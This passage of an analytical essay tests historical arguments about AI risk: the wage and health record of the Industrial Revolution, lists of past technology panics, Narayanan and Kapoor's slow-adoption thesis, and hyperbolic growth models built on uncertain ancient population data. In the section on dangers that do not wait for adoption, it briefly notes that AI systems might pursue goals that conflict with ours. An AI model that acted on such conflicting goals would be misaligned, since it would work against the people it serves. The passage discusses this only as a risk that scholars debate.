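Much of the disagreement between Clark and Feinstein is about prices. Suppose that food goes up by 20 per cent, clothes halve in price and everything else stays the same. The cost of living rises by 7 per cent for a family that spends 60 per cent of its money on food and 10 per cent on clothes, but falls by 7 per cent for one that spends 40 per cent on food and 30 per cent on clothes. These figures are invented, but cotton cloth did become much cheaper. If money wages are constant, the first family's real wage falls and the second's rises.

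In an earlier paper, *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen compared the two price indices item by item and built a new one from the parts he thought best, which came out much closer to Feinstein's. Allen is a party to the dispute, so his selection is not neutral. But he also ran his later model with Clark's wages, and the pause still appeared in a milder form. The claim that wages lagged for a time therefore seems fairly robust to the argument over prices, but the size of the lag seems to depend on which prices are used.

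Clark also believes output grew more slowly than Crafts estimated. He thinks tax evasion hid a lot of income in 1801, because the rents he found in charity records were higher than the tax returns implied. Allen replies that those records covered new lettings. During inflation, new tenants pay more than existing ones, so Clark's method would make the country look too rich in 1801 and its later growth too slow.

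A more fundamental difficulty is that most series start from daily wages, and nobody knows exactly how many days people worked. Historians usually assumed 250 a year. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) avoids this assumption by using 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year. These men usually got food and lodging as well as cash, so the paper adds the price of a standard basket of goods to their cash pay. It assumes that men could move between annual and daily work, so that both kinds of worker would earn about the same in a year. Dividing annual pay by the daily rate then gives the number of days worked, which rose from fewer than 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

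A labourer on a shilling a day who works 310 days a year instead of 250 earns 24 per cent more, though his daily wage hasn't changed. On this evidence, incomes had been rising since about 1600, with a sharp setback during the wars with France in the 1790s, and they stayed closer to output per person than earlier estimates had shown. Humphries and Weisdorf therefore doubt that there was much of a pause.

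Their method of estimating the working year would overstate how much day labourers worked and earned if the men who still had annual contracts in 1800 were a favoured group. Hans-Joachim Voth's separate estimates, which put the working year as high as 330 days, give the method some support.

People also gave up free time to earn the extra income. Humphries and Weisdorf mention several possible reasons why they worked more, including a desire for new consumer goods, changes in the law and more dependants to feed. Someone who worked an extra sixty days to buy sugar and tea presumably thought the exchange worthwhile, but someone who did so because he had more children to feed may have been no better off. So the revised income figures, though higher, don't settle whether life improved.

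Most wage series also leave out women and children. Before mechanization, hand spinning employed a very large number of women, many of them in farming counties far from the new mills. Machines destroyed most of that work within a few decades, and averages of men's wages don't capture this loss. Sara Horrell and Jane Humphries studied surviving household budgets in 1992 and found that family incomes had grown less than men's earnings.

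One way around these problems is to look at what people consumed. In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?*, Joel Mokyr worked out how living standards were related to purchases of goods such as tea, sugar and tobacco between 1855 and 1900, then used that relation to estimate living standards from 1790 to 1850. He could not rule out that they had improved little or not at all. His method needs no wage data for the earlier period, but it assumes that people with a given income had the same tastes in 1800 as in 1880, and it has to account for wartime taxes and blockades.

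### Health in the towns

The evidence on health supports Manheim better than the evidence on wages does, at least for the big cities. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in provincial cities of more than 100,000 people fell from 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and was back to only 34 in the 1850s.

In England as a whole, by contrast, life expectancy rose from about 36 in the 1780s to about 41 in the 1820s, then hardly changed until the 1870s. A national average can stall even when no place is getting less healthy. If people live to 45 on average in the countryside and 30 in the cities, and the share living in cities rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the national average drops from 43.5 to 40.5. (These figures are also invented.) In 1841 no more than about one person in ten lived in the cities that Szreter and Mooney studied, so we can learn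 little about most people from them.

It is also unclear how much industry contributed to the rise in urban deaths. Romola Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain*, found that mortality rose in the 1830s mainly among children aged one to four, and in many kinds of place, including towns with little industry. The rise coincided with a period when scarlet fever was unusually deadly. One of Manheim's readers pointed out that cities had been dangerous long before factories, and in the early eighteenth century London regularly buried more people than it baptised. Manheim replied that the harm from pollution in the areas that industrialised early was clearly huge. That may be so, but showing it would require comparing those areas with equally crowded towns that burned less coal.

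Manheim credits sanitation with offsetting some of the deaths. He cites the London sewers, the Public Health Act of 1875 and John Snow's discovery in 1854 of the source of a cholera outbreak. The same reader doubted that London needed to wait so long, since Rome had aqueducts many centuries earlier. Szreter's work on local government suggests that London waited because ratepayers resisted the cost of clean water and drains. Many towns spent heavily on them only from about the 1870s, after more working men had the vote.

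Height is another measure of childhood health. Roderick Floud and colleagues found in 1990 that British army recruits born between the 1820s and the 1850s were shorter than those born just before them, which fits the evidence of unhealthy towns. But the army took volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, fewer tall and healthy men enlist, so the average recruit gets shorter even if the average man doesn't. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued in 2017 that this selection effect could account for much of the apparent decline, in which case shorter recruits might even be a sign of rising wages.

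### Harmed compared with what?

So far we have compared industrial workers with people who lived a little earlier. But the population of England more than doubled between 1760 and 1841, and Britain was at war with France for most of the time from 1793 to 1815. Both would probably have lowered wages even without factories. To say that industry harmed people, we need to compare what happened to them with what would have happened in a Britain with the same wars and population but no industry.

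Allen's model allows a rough version of this comparison. When he removes the effect of new technology by holding productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy does not grow. When he restores productivity growth but removes population growth, wages rise nearly in step with output and the pause in wage growth disappears. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson also give population a large role in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), which revises the wage evidence. They separate the effects of population from those of productivity, and find that productivity grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

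Ashton made a similar point in 1948 using the example of Ireland, whose population grew rapidly without much industry outside the north-east. About a million people died there in the famine that followed the failure of the potato crop in 1845. Ireland is an extreme case because of its dependence on one crop and the way Britain governed it. Holding population constant is also a problem, because jobs in industry probably encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children. To that extent, the comparison credits industry with solving a problem it helped to cause.

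Industry probably left the average worker's wage no lower than in this imaginary Britain, and quite possibly higher. Compared with the years before, workers' lives took a long time to improve, and some trades and young children in the cities suffered severe losses. Neither comparison shows that industry harmed *most* people in Britain, so Manheim's forecast loses some of its support. The expected rate of 3/4 came from counting both farming and industry as harmful at first. If only farming counts, the same formula gives (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 1/2, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.09 to 0.91. That is the same expected rate as with no history.

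### People outside Britain

Counting people outside Britain would partly support Manheim's argument. Lancashire's mills ran mainly on cotton that enslaved people grew in the United States. By 1850 about 1.8 million enslaved people worked on cotton there, roughly three times the number of workers in all of Britain's textile factories. Between 1790 and 1860, owners and traders forced about a million enslaved people to move from the older slave states to the south and west, largely to grow cotton, and often separated them from their families. American slavery was much older than the mills, and historians disagree about whether it would have declined without them. But owners and traders probably would not have moved so many people to cotton fields if nobody had been able to spin the crop. Including enslaved cotton workers among the people "directly involved" in industry makes its effects look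 far worse than the British figures alone do.

The effect on India, which had more than ten times as many people as Britain, is harder to judge. Indian weavers had supplied cotton cloth to much of the world, but they lost first their export markets and then much of their home market to British machine-made goods. Hand spinners, most of them women, probably lost the most. The historian Tirthankar Roy stresses that many weavers survived, partly because they could use cheap imported yarn. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue that the decline began before British factories could have caused it. They blame the break-up of the Mughal Empire and poor harvests, which raised the price of food and so the cost of labour. Indians who bought the cheaper cloth gained, but the records aren't good enough to compare their savings with the spinners' losses.

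## The argument that past technologies turned out well

Handloom weavers were right to fear what the power loom would do to them, but lists of innovations that people once feared for no good reason still include textile machines. Writers use these lists to argue that fears about AI will also prove groundless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful reassurance. They argue that powerful technologies spread slowly, which gives societies time to adapt.

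### The argument from false alarms

In a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. The full title of the commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, adds that technology "makes lives better, not worse". A columnist makes the same case in City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been*. An MIT professor had protested that nobody could prove technology would always turn out well, and the columnist answered that it always had so far.

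The evidence for this argument comes from lists of past panics. The Strategy Unit's *We’ve Been Here Before* (2026) starts with Socrates, who feared that writing would weaken people's memories, and continues with the printing press, the telegraph, the telephone and the word processor.

1. People have often raised alarms about new technologies.
2. Those alarms proved false.
3. The alarm about AI is of the same kind.
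4. It will therefore probably prove false too.

Most of the alarms on these lists were about memory, morals or jobs rather than extinction. The Express Tribune's *Your AI panic is 200 years' old* is about jobs, and claims that when a factory robot replaces one worker, five new jobs appear, for the people who build, program, operate, study and improve it. But no employer would save money by replacing one worker with five, so those five people must work on many robots, which have replaced many workers. Even a perfect record on jobs would be little evidence about whether a technology could cause extinction.

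The second premise is also doubtful. In *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 goes through the usual examples and argues that those who raised the alarm were largely correct. Algon33 criticizes Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, for comparing fears of AI to old fears about coffee. Critics said coffee houses would breed rebellion, and sometimes they did. In December 1675, Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close because customers were spreading stories about his government, though he withdrew the order within two weeks. In July 1789, Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the storming of the Bastille.

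The weavers are a stronger example. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) explains that they gained at first, when machines made yarn cheaper, but lost once power looms took over the weaving. The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about whether machines were bound to benefit workers, having once believed they were. The claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult books is much weaker, because algon33 gives no evidence for it.

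algon33 still thinks that the innovations were worth having and that the alarmists exaggerated. But this is a judgement by modern standards. A Greek who prized reciting epic poems from memory might look at us and conclude that Socrates was right, and even the Strategy Unit calls him "not entirely wrong". We can say that books were worth the loss because we are alive to read them. Extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits, so reassurance about it requires that the predicted harm didn't happen at all, not merely that the benefits outweighed it.

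The lists also leave out alarms that everyone now accepts, because warnings that proved right don't count as panics. The factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, and the physician Alice Hamilton warned against leaded petrol in 1925. Historical Blindness' *Raging Against the Machine* argues that comparing today's critics to the Luddites makes any concern about technology look baseless. *Does history say AI will kill us, take our jobs*, a review of old predictions, finds that few came true, but some did.

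### Predictions that civilisation would end

A fairer list would contain only predictions of disaster on the scale that people now fear from AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, global warming, and now AI. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice, and the article finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. By the 1930s such fears were widespread. The mining writer T. A. Rickard warned in 1932 that the metals on which civilisation depended might destroy it through war.

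That leaves about a century of history and a handful of fears, not all of which were false. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. People feared that civilisation might end if the great powers fought a nuclear war, and since they haven't fought one, nobody knows whether that fear was justified. Rickard named no particular weapon, but thirteen years after his book came out, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities. Global warming is still under way.

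A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Someone who knew only that the worst didn't happen might mistake the warning for another panic. Palladium's article looks for a common pattern in how such fears spread, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately.

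### What nine survivals can show

Suppose we put these doubts aside and treat every innovation as a test that humanity passed by surviving. The Strategy Unit's five examples and four of algon33's (coffee houses, textile machines, television and the internet) make nine such tests.

The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described applies here too, because nobody would be left to list a technology that had killed everyone. Suppose the people on each of 1,000 planets invent nine technologies, each with a 5 per cent chance of wiping out its inventors. About 630 planets survive all nine. If the chance is 40 per cent, only about 10 do. In both cases, people on every surviving planet can truthfully say that all nine technologies turned out well.

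Philosophers disagree about how much this effect weakens the evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have observed his own death, but it still seems reasonable for him to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If Leslie is right, our survival is some evidence that the risks were low.

Even if we ignore the selection effect, the evidence is weak. If each technology has an independent chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving nine in a row is (1 − *p*)⁹.

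| Chance that each technology causes extinction | Chance of surviving nine |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0.08 |

If every major invention carried a 5 per cent chance of extinction, the risk would be appalling, but we would still have a 63 per cent chance of surviving nine of them. Someone who began by thinking the risk per invention was equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent should, after nine survivals, still give the higher figure a probability of 39 per cent (0.63/(0.63 + 0.99)). At 5 per cent each, the chance of surviving every technology would fall below one in twenty only after 59 of them.

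A defender of the argument could easily reach 59 by adding zips and ballpoint pens, but nobody had any reason to think that these, or the word processor, could kill everyone, so surviving them is no evidence that we would survive inventions that could. If we count only technologies that could plausibly end humanity, the list shrinks to nuclear weapons and perhaps a few others, and we have about eighty years of experience with them.

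The record of disasters short of extinction is better evidence for the optimist, because such disasters leave survivors who can report them. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect a few to have killed a tenth or a half of humanity, and none has. This counts against a high risk from technologies similar to past ones, but the two sides disagree about whether AI is similar to them.

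### The argument from slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet rather than counting false alarms. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and they offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. Their historical argument has four steps.

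1. AI changes society when people use it, not when researchers invent it.
2. Before that happens, companies have to build products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage takes time, and better AI models don't remove most of the delays.
3. Electricity and other powerful technologies took decades to pass through these stages, and AI probably will too.
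4. Institutions therefore have time to adapt, and governments don't need drastic measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality, and cite a book by Acemoglu and Johnson on the subject. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that the internet "decimated" some professions. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful than Manheim because they think people can shape the outcome at every stage of adoption.

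Their forecast is less dismissive of AI than the word "normal" suggests. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI may matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions, and that existential threats are a valid subject for research. He still expects AI's effects to take decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replies that something on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines the essay's assumptions, observes that before ChatGPT most people would have thought "decades" was fast. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, also objects to the word, but as a critic of the technology rather than as someone who expects superintelligence.

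### How electricity changed factories

The standard account of factory electrification comes from the economist Paul David, who used it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. This brought little advantage, according to an article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* explains that this meant redesigning the entire factory and its equipment.

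According to Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took about forty years to provide half. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, which David linked to the installation of separate motors. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counts nearly half a century from the invention of the dynamo to the reorganisation of factories.

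The delay is well established, but its causes may not apply to AI. David and the historian Gavin Wright later attributed part of the 1920s surge to the labour market. War and new laws had cut immigration, which raised wages and gave factory owners a stronger reason to reorganise. The economist Jack Triplett objected in 1999 that electricity was a poor guide even to computers, because computers had become cheaper far faster than electricity had. Most users reach AI through computers and networks they already have. They still need to reorganise their work, but they face no close equivalent to building power stations and wiring factories, which was one of the slowest steps in adopting electricity.

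The delay also varies between technologies. An article from the IMF (2025) finds that computing, in its early years, raised productivity much faster than steam did, and infers that societies have become better at using new technology. We therefore can't assume a forty-year lag for AI. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. If AI is more like the microscope and mainly helps people make discoveries, we may learn little about it from the history of factory layouts.

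A slow start can also give a false impression of how a transition will end. *Big tech transitions are slow* describes how railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods between stations and farms. An American census report of 1860 remarked on the "extraordinary increase" in their number. Horses lost most of their work to cars, lorries and tractors only decades later, so an observer in 1860 could reasonably have concluded from the data that engines would always need horses.

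### Adoption by 2026

The forecast of slow adoption can now be partly checked. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that 22 per cent of US firms used AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people on Earth, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Adoption looks gradual in the figures for American firms and extremely fast in OpenAI's.

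The two figures measure different things. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT all day counts as one weekly user, and so does a teenager who asks it one question. In the survey of firms, a shop with three employees counts as much as a company with a million. An office worker who uses a chatbot without telling her employer adds to OpenAI's total but perhaps not to the share of firms.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress this difference in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how much they use it or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried them on a given day. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative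 AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

One of their examples is weaker now than when they wrote. They dismissed a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months, partly because it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. OpenAI's latest total is six times that.

The share of firms using AI is also rising faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. It rose four percentage points in eight months, and if it keeps rising at that rate, half of all US firms will use AI in 2031, less than nine years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took about forty years to provide half of factory power. But this comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm counts as a user even if it does very little with AI, while David's figure is a share of all factory power. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of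 working hours spent using it, which was still very small when Narayanan gave his talk.

The figures suggest that people have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity, but they don't refute the claim that deeper changes to work will be slow. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians that people were adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

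### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

AI might cause a catastrophe even if adoption is slow. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two main routes from AI to human extinction. People might misuse AI or have an accident with it, or AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with ours. Neither route obviously requires most firms to reorganise around AI first. A dangerous system might even do harm while its developers were still testing it.

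Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They reply in their guide that it would not produce superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *At a glance*, they list an essay from August 2026 which argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Its evidence is two case studies, which can't show how long this will remain true.

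They also call their view almost tautological and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. A view is hard to test if hardly any news can count against it, but they do make two predictions that could fail. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

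Two newer results make Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in both predictions look less justified than it did in 2025, though neither refutes them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and on current trends they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would still not amount to outperforming them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, but giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, even though it costs her money.

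Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks the dangers in hacking and biology justify extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

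They prefer resilience because they think strict controls on AI would have serious drawbacks and would probably fail. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To contain dangerous abilities, a government might have to license every powerful model and ban the free release of others, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective. Narayanan adds in his slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and companies. Resilience relies on many separate defences, such as better-protected hospital computers and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

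The best historical evidence for this argument comes from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Defenders responded with safer software, rewards for people who reported flaws, and automatic tools for finding them, even though attackers could use the same tools. The US government tried to restrict encryption software but later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

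The history of computer worms is a good precedent for attacks that people can survive and learn from. Programmers learned to stop worms partly because the early ones exposed what was wrong. An engineered pathogen that killed a large share of humanity might leave no chance to apply the lesson. Checks on DNA orders could prevent such an attack, but the history of worms gives us little reason to expect those checks to be good enough.

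Resilience also depends on governments using the time they have. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events may force governments into the drastic measures that Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to avoid.

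## The argument that economic growth keeps accelerating

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly because electricity and other technologies did. Several writers who look much further back expect the opposite. When nearly everyone farmed, the world economy took many centuries to double, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. They argue that if growth has sped up that much before, it could speed up again, and that AI is the most likely cause.

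1. Economic growth sped up after farming began, and again with industry.
2. Whatever sped it up then could do so again.
3. Much faster growth would bring dangerous technologies soon and close together.
4. People would have little time to make those technologies safe.

The argument concerns total output, so it doesn't depend on whether early farmers or British workers were better off than the people before them. Until about 1800, most people lived so near subsistence that output grew mainly because population did, and total output could rise even if people were hungrier.

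### Smooth acceleration or sudden jumps

The economist Michael Kremer published the classic version of the argument in 1993. He claimed that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy, which he measured by population. He explained this with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people, so a large population grows faster than a small one.

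Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied a similar idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His model includes random shocks, like the Black Death, whose effects carry forward into later growth. When he ran it repeatedly from 10,000 BC, the economy took off before 3000 BC in one simulated history and had not taken off by AD 5000 in others. When he started it from the real economy of 2019, output became infinite in 2047 in the median simulation, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

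Robin Hanson, another economist, thinks growth accelerates in jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides two million years of history into three "modes", each with its own steady growth rate, and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison. These are the figures from his preferred version, as revised in 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
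|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

In Hanson's model, an economy growing at full industrial speed doubles every 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown that fast, because in the model industry is still taking over from farming. To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will be faster than industry by one of the factors in the last column. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In a later version (2000), Hanson asks whether such a long view of growth could justify the high share prices of the time.

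The precision of this forecast is misleading. Hanson also tried a model that adds four exponential curves together, and it fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. That model put the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. He then fitted both models to only the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century. The economy actually grew 37-fold. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred model, which produced the forecast of about two weeks, predicted 22-fold.

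Hanson's preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. Its figures imply that the world economy would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's data it only doubled.

The blogger Holden Karnofsky, whose review of living standards came up earlier, argues in his "most important century" series that AI able to automate science and technology could make this century decisive for humanity's future by causing explosive economic growth. His case is partly theoretical, and he cites the long record of accelerating growth to support the theory.

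### How a growth curve reaches infinity

The smooth version of the argument fits in one equation. If *y* is output and *g* is its growth rate, then

*g* = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>,

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. When *B* is 0, the growth rate is always *s*, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *B* is 1, as Kremer found, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Roodman's estimate of *B* is about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by a little under half.

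Whenever *B* is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the projected curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Output rises by *s* × *y*<sup>1+*B*</sup> a year. Solving that equation gives

*y*<sup>−*B*</sup> = *y*₀<sup>−*B*</sup> − *Bst*,

where *y*₀ is today's output and *t* is the number of years from now. The right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero after 1/(*Bg*) years, where *g* is today's growth rate. At that moment *y* is infinite. If the economy is growing at 3 per cent a year, this takes 33 years when *B* is 1 and about 61 years when *B* is 0.55.

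Roodman's date of 2047 is much sooner than that, 28 years after his data end. In his model, the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has been growing. For the curve to reach infinity in 28 years with *B* at 0.55, the economy would have to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year, roughly twice the actual rate. The date therefore depends on growth soon returning to a trend it has already fallen below.

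Nobody expects economic output to become infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The infinity comes partly from the mathematics, which treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that reach the whole world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread. With steps of a realistic size, output never becomes infinite, but it can still become enormous. Roodman gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again,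 so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation, the economy can add four units of each instead of one, which takes each from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled each generation.

Most textbook models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world gets. Roodman finds that implausible because richer societies spend more on research. His objection is reasonable, but his alternative also relies on strong assumptions. When he adds natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model's output collapses instead of exploding. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and might shoot up or crash, and he treats the date when the model's output becomes infinite as only a hint of that instability.

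### Guesses about ancient populations

A curve that covers twelve thousand years needs figures for the ancient world. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examines where those figures come from. He reviews several sets of population estimates, including recent archaeological ones that he believes economists had not used before, and tests Kremer's claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy.

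Garfinkel found very little support for this argument. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures for the period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Most of the other data did not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and the best-founded data were at least weakly in tension with it. He also found that Kremer's model might not predict hyperbolic growth at all if one number in it were replaced with newer estimates, and that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

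He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he thinks this could have been a one-off transition from slow to fast growth, and that the evidence supports that explanation at least as well as it supports a long-standing trend of acceleration. His main conclusion is that nobody knows much about growth before those centuries.

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane has since examined the most widely used source of ancient population figures, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer and Hanson took figures from the book, and Roodman's starting figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC matches the one it gives. The three analyses are therefore less independent of each other than they seem.

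Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) shows that most of the figures for years before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones were candid about this. They wrote of north-west Africa that "there is really nothing on which to base any calculations before the 19th century", but they still gave population figures for it. They assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900. Their figures show the population doubling between AD 1 and AD 1000 in about a third of countries.

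The figure for the whole world in AD 1 has a worse problem. McEvedy and Jones defended it partly by saying that it fitted the rising curve of population growth, which they thought everyone accepted. An economist who uses their figure to work out the shape of that curve is therefore partly getting their assumption back.

Whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down can depend on the population estimate for AD 1. Suppose there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 450 million in 1500. If there were 200 million in AD 1, the population doubled about every 1,770 years before then and every 1,280 years afterward, so growth accelerated. If there were 300 million, the doubling time rose from about 1,610 years to 2,560, so growth slowed. Under these assumptions, growth accelerated only if the population in AD 1 was below about 243 million.

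A U.S. Census Bureau table lists published estimates of world population that range from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. The shortest doubling time these estimates allow comes from growth from 1 million to 400 million, and the longest from growth from 10 million to 170 million.

| Period | Shortest doubling time | Longest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
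| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1,160 years | 2,450 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 900 years | 17,000 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 210 years | 510 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 90 years | 220 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 70 years | 110 years |

These ranges may still understate the uncertainty, because people who estimate ancient populations look at one another's totals. Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones's agreement with earlier authors is largely built into their method. Even so, the table clearly shows that growth was faster after 1500 than before. The data are too uncertain to tell whether it had been speeding up during the previous eleven thousand years.

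Growth before farming is even less certain, but it must have been extremely slow on average. Hanson cites genetic evidence that two million years ago the population was about 10,000. If it had doubled even once every 10,000 years, it would have reached an impossible size long before farming began. But a slow average doesn't mean growth was steady. People may have multiplied quickly whenever they reached new land or the climate improved, and then stopped when food ran short. In that case, average growth was higher after farming began partly because farming caused one large increase in the number of people the land could feed.

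The claim that growth accelerated with farming therefore still holds as a comparison of averages over long periods. This is enough to show that growth rates have changed greatly in the past, but not that they rose smoothly with the size of the economy. Archaeologists have also shown that farming reached different regions thousands of years apart, so a world average can look smooth even if growth jumped in each region.

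### Replies to the data problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this criticism. In his reply to Garfinkel's review, he agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the first figure would erase the acceleration. But he thought discarding them should barely change anyone's mind about whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps, because it removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration and one of the main pieces of evidence against it.

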